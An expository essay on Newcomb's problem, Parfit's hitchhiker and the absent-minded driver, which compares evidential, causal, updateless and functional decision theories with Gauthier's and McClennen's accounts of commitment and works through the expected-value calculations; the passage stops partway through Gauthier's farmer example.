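# Updateless and policy-level decision theories: genuine commitments or devices for winning Newcomb's problem?

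## Newcomb's problem and what it means to maximise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. On the more usual accounts, an agent chooses the best act still open to it when it acts. On updateless and policy-level theories, the agent asks which general way of acting would have been best to settle on beforehand, and acts that way even when something else would now bring a better result. Most of the discussion concerns a few puzzles in which somebody predicts what the agent will do and hands out rewards accordingly. The theories do well in those puzzles, but it is less clear whether they describe a real form of commitment or are only rules that happen to win the rewards.

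### Expected utility and dominance

Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results. If a ticket has a three-in-four chance of winning a prize with a utility of 100, and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected utility is 75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the orthodox theory of rational choice as the rule that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. In this literature, to maximise is to follow that rule. The puzzles below use dollars in place of utility, so a million dollars is worth a thousand times as much to the agent as a thousand dollars.

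Another principle, dominance, lets an agent choose between acts without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it turns out better in at least one possible state of the world and worse in none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of how reasoning from dominance can fail. A student decides not to study for an exam because he thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance is a safe guide only where the state of the world does not depend on the act, and philosophers disagree about which kind of dependence counts.

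That disagreement gives rise to the two main versions of expected-utility theory. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) supposes, for each act, that it has learned it will perform that act, and asks how likely each outcome would then be. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility given those probabilities. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what each act might bring about, and chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility.

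The two rules usually agree, because acts are usually evidence for the things they cause. They disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. Suppose smoking were harmless, but an inborn condition caused both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of the condition, which is a reason to abstain on the simplest form of EDT but not on CDT, because abstaining would not remove the condition.

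Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, locate the difference between evidential and causal decision theory in one term of the formula. Let K stand for the facts that the act A cannot causally influence. The evidential agent weights the possibilities for K by Pr(K | A), the probability of K given that it performs A, while the causal agent weights them by Pr(K). The rest of the calculation is the same, and both agents end up with an expected utility.

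### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two rules give opposite answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In Nozick's version, people are extremely confident that a certain being can predict their choices. The version now in general use specifies how accurate the predictor is.

Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares specify that 99% of her past forecasts were correct. The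 agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential agent treats its own choice as a clue to the forecast. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) has the arithmetic:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

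So the evidential agent takes one box, by a wide margin.

The causal agent reasons that the predictor has already acted, so the contents of box B are fixed. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth the same amount plus the $1,000 in box A. The agent does not need to know p, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. Dominance gives the same answer, since the two-boxing figure is $1,000 higher in each column of the table.

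Nozick presented the case as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility. The conflict disappears if the agent computes expected utility causally, as Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter and Allan Gibbard and William Harper later argued at length. On their reading, two-boxers are maximising expected utility too. People who agree that one should maximise expected utility can therefore still disagree about how many boxes to take, even without considering policies.

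*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) specifies several details that rule out easy ways to avoid the problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. The agent has ample time to think after the boxes are closed, and may change its mind. It cares only about the money from this one round, so it has no reason to build a reputation for later rounds.

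The conflict does not, however, require a highly accurate predictor. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly between taking one box and taking both. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of the professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

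### When the agent can see the money

The evidential agent gets the million in the original problem, but not when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see what is in box B before choosing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of this version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

Now suppose the agent can see that both boxes are full. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000. The causal agent takes both, for the same reason as before. The evidential agent now does too, because it can already see the million in box B and its choice gives it no further evidence about what the box contains.

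A predictor can foresee this reasoning, so agents of either kind will almost always find box B empty, while an agent who would leave the $1,000 will almost always find it full. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this in *On Functional Decision Theory* but still holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

The exact wording of Yudkowsky and Soares's rule matters. The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on finding box B full, and that forecast determines whether box B is full. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses an older version, which he credits to Gibbard and Harper, where the predictor fills the box if she expects one-boxing, with no mention of what the agent sees. That version has to exclude some agents, such as one who would take only box B on finding it empty but both boxes on finding box B full, because he would falsify any forecast.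 Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the predictor correctly foresees that this agent would take both boxes if box B were full, so she leaves it empty.

Before the predictor makes her forecast, causal and evidential agents would both gladly bind themselves to leave the $1,000. This would be a precommitment, a step an agent takes in advance that ties it to a later act. If they cannot precommit, they are still free to choose when they reach the boxes, and so they find an empty box.

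### A ride out of the desert

The other standard case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver comes by. She offers to take the agent to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and give it to her. She can't enforce the bargain once they are there, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

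Suppose the agent has reached the city. Paying the $1,000 now would gain it nothing, because it has already been rescued. Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should keep the money. But an agent that knows it will reason this way cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver, noticing this, leaves it behind.

The parts correspond closely to those of the transparent boxes:

| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
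|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | The predictor | The driver |
| What the agent gets if she expects $1,000 to be given up | $1,000,000 in box B | Rescue, worth $1,000,000 |
| Where the agent then chooses | In front of two full boxes | In the city, already safe |
| What keeping to the expected act costs | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two choices "precisely equivalent". That is right for an agent facing the full boxes and a hitchhiker who has reached the city, but the problems differ slightly in their other outcomes. An agent who finds box B empty can still take $1,000, whereas a hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing more to decide.

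Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes, despite the shared structure of the two cases. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible. The money is vivid in one story and death in the other, and cheating someone who has just saved your life seems morally wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor does not. This moral difference is a reason for caution in using the hitchhiker case. A person may think the hitchhiker should pay because he owes the driver gratitude, and that judgement is no evidence for a theory of rational self-interest.

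### Acts, dispositions and policies

Whether an agent is maximising depends on whether it is choosing among individual acts or policies. An agent can seem to have stopped maximising when it leaves the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, or when it pays a driver who has already rescued it and cannot make it pay.

So far the options have been acts, single things the agent can do at a given moment. If agents should rank acts, then the agent gives up $1,000 for nothing when it faces the full boxes, and it is fair to call it "non-maximising".

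An agent might also rank dispositions, which are standing tendencies to choose in a certain way that others may be able to detect or predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while denying that one-boxing is itself rational. On this view, the best disposition leads to an act that is not the best one available, even though the same standard of value is used to judge both.

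A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. With transparent boxes, the agent might see box B full or empty, and two acts are available in each case, so there are four policies. One is "leave the $1,000 if box B is full, take both boxes if it is empty". Judging a policy ex ante means judging it by the agent's beliefs before it makes the observation. At that point the agent does not know whether it will see a full box, and a policy of leaving the $1,000 has the great advantage of making a full box likely.

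Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best ex ante and follows it whatever it then observes. Wei Dai sketched the idea in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the policy version compactly. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes EU(f), the expected utility of implementing f, and picks the mapping f\* with the highest value. When an input X arrives, the agent outputs f\*(X) and calculates nothing further. The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not revise its probabilities in light of X and then choose again.

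Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to updateless decision theory. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function, the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice, wherever anyone computes or predicts that output. Yudkowsky and Soares present EDT, CDT and FDT as expected-utility theories that differ in how the agent imagines what would happen if it acted differently.

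The label "non-maximising" is disputed because the two sides disagree about whether expected utility should rank acts or policies. They can agree on every figure in the puzzles and still disagree about whether the agent facing the full boxes is maximising. Since an expected-utility formula can be applied to either acts or policies, a theory that contains one still needs an argument that policies are the right thing to rank, and that the ranking made beforehand should still govern the agent's choice after it has seen the boxes.

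### Telling a commitment from a device

A rule that picks the profitable option in these cases may capture something about what it means for an agent to be committed, or it may be a device whose only merit is that it wins. Three questions help to tell which.

Following the theory can mean accepting a certain loss. In advance, being ready to leave the $1,000 is an excellent bet, but in front of the full boxes, leaving it is a sure loss, as is paying the driver. These two cases are only a mild test of whether the theory still holds when the loss is certain, because $1,000 is small beside $1 million. Making an exception for sure losses would mean giving up the cases that motivated the theory, but without an exception, the theory also applies to versions in which the sure loss is terrible.

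Meacham's cohesive decision theory may not be specified independently of the verdicts its defenders want from it. Roughly, it tells an agent to do what it would earlier have wanted to bind itself to do. But the answer can vary with how much earlier, with what beliefs, and with what the agent supposes would have happened had it bound itself differently. If defenders can adjust those settings from puzzle to puzzle, they are only using the theory to restate answers they reached some other way. FDT is also incompletely specified, since Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general method for working out what depends on the output of a decision function.

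One test of the theory is whether it makes a difference where no ideal predictor exists. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who calls Newcomb's problem "a science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees, arguing that a predictor using present-day means and ordinary statistical patterns could do well enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, though he also thinks that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. The hitchhiker's driver is more familiar still. According to the LessWrong page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, her motives are understandable: she wants her money and would rather not go to a small claims court to get it. But courts and reputations often give people reason enough to pay, so to pass the test, a theory must make a difference in cases where those ordinary incentives are not enough.

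### Four positions

Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares keep the rule of maximising expected utility but apply it to a policy, or to the output of a decision function, rather than to a single act.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen depart from the standard rule more openly. Gauthier's "constrained maximisation" is a disposition to cooperate with those one expects to cooperate, even when one would gain more by defecting. McClennen's "resolute choice" is the view that an agent may rationally carry out a plan it has adopted even if it later prefers to do otherwise.

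Defenders of CDT can reply that it may well be rational to acquire a useful disposition, but that the acts it later produces may still be irrational.

The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* sets out the remaining view, that loyalty to one's past self is a requirement independent of the theory of rational choice.

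## The view that choosing a policy is still maximisation

Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent can leave the visible $1,000 in the transparent boxes and still be maximising expected utility. The case for this view is mostly algebra, which shows how little changes in ordinary problems and where the change occurs.

### One formula, three readings

Yudkowsky and Soares put EDT, CDT and FDT under a single formula, which they adapt from Gibbard and Harper:

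EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, and U(oⱼ) is the utility of each. The hooked arrow means "if the agent did a, the outcome would be oⱼ", and the three theories differ in how they read it. Write V for the utility of whatever outcome results and E for an expected value. Each agent then picks the act that maximises one of these:

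- EDT: E[V | Act = a, Obs = x]
- CDT: E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The evidential agent adds a to its evidence. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a value, recomputes everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. A causal agent applies the operator to its physical act, while a functional agent applies it to a variable representing the output of its own decision procedure, given its probabilities P, its map G of what depends on what, and the observation x. The predictor's forecast depends on that output, so the forecast also changes when the agent imagines deciding otherwise.

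The FDT rule also uses the observation, x, differently. A causal agent treats x as evidence and discards every possibility in which it would have seen something else, whereas in the FDT rule x only identifies which output the agent is setting. An FDT agent looking at two full boxes therefore still includes the possibility that box B is empty in its calculation. When it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines that it would probably have seen box B empty.

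Yudkowsky and Soares support their classification with the philosopher James Joyce's 1999 theorem that an agent whose conditional preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise a formula of this kind. The theorem does not settle how to read the arrow. Joyce thought that causal and evidential theorists agree about how to value prospects but differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", and Yudkowsky and Soares place FDT in the same family. In the thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a policy-based form of CDT and also finds that the rival theories share the expected-utility principle but disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing options.

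Yudkowsky and Soares treat dominance in the same way. Two-boxing dominates if we hold the forecast fixed while varying the act, but switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer if we instead hold fixed the link between forecast and decision. Each reading of the arrow gives a different notion of dominance, so on their view dominance cannot settle which reading is right.

Joyce's theorem can't settle it either, because it leaves the interpretation of the arrow open and so allows bad readings as well as good ones. The theorem can be used to answer the charge that an FDT agent values outcomes in a peculiar way, which would be a fair charge against an agent whose ranking of policies violated the axioms. But it gives no reason to imagine an empty box while looking at a full one.

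### From outputs to policies

Dai's first version of UDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also ranked single outputs. The agent is an algorithm that receives an input X, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output Y. For each possible Y, it computes how the world would run if the algorithm returned Y on X everywhere it appears. It then weights the utility of each possible history by that history's prior probability, adds up the results, and returns the Y with the highest total.

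Dai later found a fault in this version. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with a coin toss. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent thinks it would have answered "$10" in that other case with probability q. Answering "$10" is then worth 10q and "$20" is worth 20(1 − q), so an agent with q above two-thirds asks for the smaller sum. Its counterpart can reason the same way, in which case both answer "$10".

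The repaired version, UDT 1.1, ranks whole policies. "Say $20 whatever the coin shows" is worth $20, and no other policy is worth as much. In McAllister's notation the value of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it implements f.

The published FDT rule ranks outputs for one observation at a time, so it is closer to Dai's first version. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formulation that ranks policies, and that the choice matters only in certain problems with several agents. FDT and UDT differ more deeply in how the agent works out what follows from a policy. FDT uses surgery on a graph. Dai hoped to use ordinary conditioning, as in EDT, with a probability distribution that covers uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Both approaches need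 an account of counterpossibles, which are suppositions that a function gives an output it does not in fact give.

### Where ranking policies changes nothing

In most problems, choosing a policy without updating leads to exactly the same acts as updating would, even though ignoring one's evidence sounds like a strange way to maximise anything.

Let s stand for a state of the world and o for an observation, and let Pr(s, o) be the agent's prior probability for the two together. A policy π prescribes the act π(o) when the agent observes o, and u(π(o), s) is the utility of doing that act in state s. The prior expected utility of the policy is

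V(π) = Σₒ Σₛ Pr(s, o) · u(π(o), s)

Now suppose the policy has no influence on Pr(s, o). Since Pr(s, o) = Pr(o) · Pr(s | o), we can rewrite the sum as

V(π) = Σₒ Pr(o) · [ Σₛ Pr(s | o) · u(π(o), s) ]

Each observation o has one term, which depends on the policy only through π(o), the act prescribed for o. Changing that act leaves the other terms unchanged, so the agent can find the best policy by maximising each term separately. The factor Pr(o) is a positive constant within its term, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The expression in square brackets is the act's expected utility by the agent's beliefs after observing o. The best policy is therefore to update on what one observes and then maximise expected utility.

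Suppose a company must decide whether to drill a site that has a 20% chance of holding oil. Drilling gains 300 if there is oil and loses 100 if there is none. A survey comes back positive 90% of the time when there is oil and 20% of the time when there isn't. Drilling after a positive survey contributes 0.18 × 300 − 0.16 × 100 = 38 to the value of a policy, and drilling after a negative one contributes 0.02 × 300 − 0.64 × 100 = −58, so the best policy is to drill only after a positive survey. A company that instead updated after a positive survey would put the chance of oil at about 53% and the value of drilling at about 112, which is the same 38 divided by the 34% chance of a positive result.

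Dai's 2009 post has a similar example. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and an algorithm must state the probability of red before each draw and is scored logarithmically for accuracy. The algorithm never updates, but the function from past draws to predictions with the best average score divides the number of red balls remaining by the total number remaining, which is the answer a Bayesian would give.

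This result is the strongest part of the case. An updateless agent responds to evidence from surveys and urn draws as any other agent would, so its method departs from the standard one only where an assumption of the derivation fails.

### When the probabilities depend on the policy

A predictor breaks the assumption that the policy has no influence on Pr(s, o). The probability becomes Pr(s, o; π), which depends on the whole policy. The act prescribed for one observation now affects how likely the agent is to make another, so the terms can no longer be maximised separately.

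With a predictor who is 99% accurate, the four policies for the transparent boxes have these values:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Chance B is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
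| Take both | Take B only | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy beats always taking both boxes by $979,010. Leaving the $1,000 when box B is full costs $1,000 in 99% of cases, or $990 on average, but it raises the chance of a full box by 98 percentage points, which is worth $980,000. An agent that first updates on seeing a full box counts only the cost, because it then assigns probability 1 to the box being full whatever it does.

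If the predictor only guesses, box B is full half the time under every policy, so the best policy is to take both boxes. With these sums, leaving the $1,000 becomes the better policy once the predictor's accuracy passes about 50.03%.

In standard theory, a rational agent never expects free information to make it worse off, since it could always ignore what it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold in this problem. If it couldn't see into box B, it would face the original Newcomb problem and take one box, with an expectation of $990,000. An agent that ranks policies gains nothing from a blindfold, because the policies it compares already include every way of ignoring what it sees. In this respect it behaves more like a textbook maximiser than the evidential agent does.

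Ranking policies is only part of what separates FDT from CDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, divide the difference into two independent changes. One is updatelessness, which requires more than ranking decision rules, since an agent that picked a rule after conditioning on the full box would still take the $1,000. The other replaces physical causation with logical causation, under which a decision influences every place where the same function runs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already listed policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate insights.

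A prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code brings out the second change. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Neither agent observes anything before choosing, so updating is not at issue. MacDermott and colleagues combine the two changes into six theories:

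| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the purest example of the view that only the object of evaluation changes. It keeps physical causation, ranks decision rules, and leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. It also defects against the twin, because changing its own rule has no physical effect on the other machine. To cooperate, the agent must think that its decision also settles the twin's, which is a claim about what depends on what. FDT makes this claim, so saying that it changes only the object of evaluation slightly understates the change.

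### The absent-minded driver

The derivation also assumed that an agent makes each observation at most once. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a case, with no predictor, where that assumption fails. In the version in Milano and Perea's *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024), a driver on a motorway must pass one exit and leave at the next to get home, which is worth 4. Leaving at the first exit puts him on a frightening road, worth 0, and passing both takes him to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he won't remember whether he has passed the first.

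He can't plan to do different things at the two exits. He can choose a probability p of continuing whenever he sees one. He then reaches the motel with probability p², home with probability p(1 − p), and the frightening road with probability 1 − p, so the plan is worth

V(p) = 1 · p² + 4 · p(1 − p) + 0 · (1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0.

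When he sees an exit, it seems reasonable for him to give probability 0.6 to being at the first, because under the plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. Suppose he now reconsiders p for both exits while holding that 0.6 fixed. His expected payoff is 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p), which is 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan as soon as he starts carrying it out.

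The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry rejected that calculation. They argued that the driver controls only what he does at the exit he is at, so he should treat his conduct at the other exit as fixed. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now and keeping to the plan afterwards is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Itzhak Gilboa reached the same condition by treating the driver as two players, with chance deciding which acts first.

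Milano and Perea disagree. They model the journey as two time periods and argue that a driver who sees an exit learns that he isn't already on the frightening road in the second period. If he updates on that and treats his choice of p as governing both exits, the best p is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. They prove that, in their model, any other way of updating exposes him to a set of bets on which he is sure to lose. They accept that two-thirds is the best plan before departure, but hold that he faces a different problem on the road.

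Judged from the start of the journey, a plan to continue with probability 0.53 is worth about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for a probability of two-thirds. The loss is small, but it shows that a careful Bayesian who updates and maximises can still choose a worse plan than he could have made before setting out. A policy theorist will say that this is why we should rank plans. Milano and Perea can reply that the driver has no reason to stick to the answer to a question he no longer faces.

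### When the agent might be somewhere else

In Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis, the driver evaluates only his present act, by its causal effects, and still accepts the best plan. If causal maximisers could reach the best plan this way in general, ranking policies would be less of a departure than it appears.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far the result extends in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The driver's 0.6 is an example of what they call generalised thirding, where an agent's credence that it is at a given point is proportional to the number of times it expects to be there. The driver expects to be at the first exit once and at the second 2/3 times on average, so the credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a causal agent with these credences can accept any policy that is best ex ante, if everything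 that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent or the same agent at another moment. An agent accepts a policy if it sees no better act available now when it expects to follow that policy.

The driver's case shows why. For a driver who expects to continue with probability p, continuing now is better than leaving now by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of V(p), and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to see. At the best plan the slope is zero, so neither act is better. More generally, an act's causal advantage is proportional to how much a slight shift towards it would raise the policy's prior value. At a maximum, no slight shift raises that value, so no act has a causal advantage.

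Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her forecast by simulating the agent. An agent facing the boxes cannot then tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5, one-boxing has a causal advantage of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, because a simulated choice to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box. Seeing a full box in the transparent version would not tell the agent which it is, since the predictor has to simulate what the agent does on seeing one.

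Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins who are not exact copies. They assume that the other party's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, and that the agent and its counterparts randomise independently each time they choose. Under those conditions, there are always beliefs about its own location that let a causal agent accept the ex ante best policy.

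However, the agent may also accept worse policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who is woken twice with her memory erased and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora behaves as if she polled three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and followed the majority five times in six. Dorothea should therefore give probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. She can accept cooperating with probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and worth about 2.19 to her. She can also accept always defecting, worth about 2.08, or cooperating with probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy and worth about 1.68. She can accept the worst policy because the slope of expected value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

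The method also has a limit that no adjustment of beliefs can remove. Some counterparts' responses change abruptly with the policy, as when a predictor treats even the slightest chance of two-boxing as two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such abrupt changes are possible, there is a problem whose only ex ante best policy is unacceptable to a causal agent under any reasonable theory of its location. A theory is reasonable in their sense if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being an exact copy of itself and gives no credence to being somewhere it has no chance of being.

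These theorems narrow the gap between ranking acts and ranking policies but don't close it. A causal agent can often accept the best policy, but it needs a further principle to choose that policy over the others it could accept, and prior expected utility is the obvious candidate. The agent's beliefs about where it might be are also odd when the predictor simulates nobody. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything certain to act as it does, even a forecast in someone's head. This will persuade people who think that where an agent might be depends only on its function, but others will suspect that the agent has picked its beliefs to fit the policy.

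### Spohn's causal argument for one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues for one-boxing from causal premises, without relying on the agent being uncertain about its location. An ordinary causal model treats the agent's act as uncaused. Spohn adds a "reflexive" model, in which the agent represents its own decision situation (its beliefs, desires and intentions) as the cause of its act. If the predictor forecasts by tracking that situation, the situation also causes her forecast and, through the forecast, the contents of box B.

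The agent can now compare the effects of being in one decision situation or another. A situation that leads to one-boxing causes a forecast of one-boxing and, 99% of the time, a million dollars. A situation that leads to two-boxing usually causes an empty box. The expected payoffs are still the familiar $990,000 and $11,000, but here they measure causal effects, with no influence running backwards in time. The reasoning does not extend to the harmless-smoking case, because the agent's decision situation does not cause the inborn condition.

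Cooper and colleagues group Spohn with Yudkowsky and Soares because all three treat the prediction as depending on the agent. An agent who might be a simulation influences the prediction if it is one and the real choice if it is not, whereas Spohn's agent influences both.

The argument depends on when the decision situation begins. If the predictor studies an agent who has already settled how to choose, that settled state causes the forecast in the ordinary way. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who instead works from the agent's DNA at birth. Nothing the agent later believes or intends causes that forecast, so from any point after birth the causally best policy is to take both boxes, although the evidence still favours taking one. A theorist who wants to one-box in this case must either evaluate policies from a point before the agent existed or, like Yudkowsky and Soares, stop using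 physical causation to measure what a decision influences.

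## The view that keeping to a plan departs from maximisation

On Gauthier's and McClennen's theories, as on the updateless ones, a hitchhiker who has reached the city should pay the driver. Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the hitchhiker is maximising over policies. Gauthier would say that the hitchhiker knows they could do better by keeping the money, and is rational to pay anyway. He wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep fair agreements, while McClennen wanted to defend people whose preferences violate the axioms of expected-utility theory.

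### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will bring it the most utility. A constrained maximiser does the same, except that it cooperates on fair terms with those it expects to cooperate.

The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Two straightforward maximisers defect, because defecting gives each of them a better outcome whatever the other does. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other cooperate, and both end up better off. If the game has several rounds, both types may reciprocate cooperation in earlier rounds, but McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that only the constrained maximiser will still cooperate in the last one.

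Constraint benefits an agent by giving it more opportunities to cooperate. People who can recognise a straightforward maximiser will leave it out of arrangements that would have benefited it. Gauthier calls people "translucent", meaning that others judge their dispositions better than chance but sometimes get them wrong. Whether constraint is beneficial therefore depends on how often cooperators recognise each other and how often defectors exploit them.

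Let defecting against a cooperator be worth 1 and cooperating with a defector 0. Mutual cooperation is worth c and mutual defection d, with c greater than d and both between 0 and 1. A fraction r of the population is constrained. Two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other, and so cooperate, with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator while he sees what she is with probability q, and he exploits her. In all other meetings both defect. The expected utilities are:

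- Constrained: d + r · p · (c − d) − (1 − r) · q · d
- Straightforward: d + r · q · (1 − d)

Both start from d. The constrained maximiser gains c − d whenever she cooperates with another of her kind, and loses d whenever a defector exploits her. The straightforward maximiser gains 1 − d from each person he exploits. Constraint has the higher expected utility when

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d / [r(c − d)]

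In Gauthier's example c is 2/3 and d is 1/3, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, the ratio p/q must exceed 3. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 the ratio is 4, and constraint is worth about 0.43, compared with 0.40 for straightforward maximising. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3 the ratio is 2, and constraint is worth about 0.38, compared with 0.43. If one person in ten is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11, and it must exceed 2 however many people are constrained.

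The condition treats r as a fact about other people that the agent can find out. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument therefore works only for a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everybody is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on what they choose. With a ratio of 4, for example, constraint is the better choice only if more than a third of the population is already constrained, so nobody in a population of straightforward maximisers has reason to be the first to change.

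Even where the condition holds, it shows only that the disposition is worth having. To conclude that the act is rational too, Gauthier needs the further premise that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. He admits that the cooperator knows she is "not choosing the maximizing action" (quoted in MacIntosh 1989, *Two Gauthiers?*).

### Assurances, threats and bad luck

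Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives a new account of when to keep to a commitment, beginning with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's the week after. Both will do better if they harvest together, and the neighbour will help if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him he has nothing to gain by helping her. If he thinks he should always do what will be best for him at the time, he knows he will have sufficient reason not to help her, so he can't sincerely assure her that he will. Because she is a good judge of sincerity, she won't help him, and he harvests alone.

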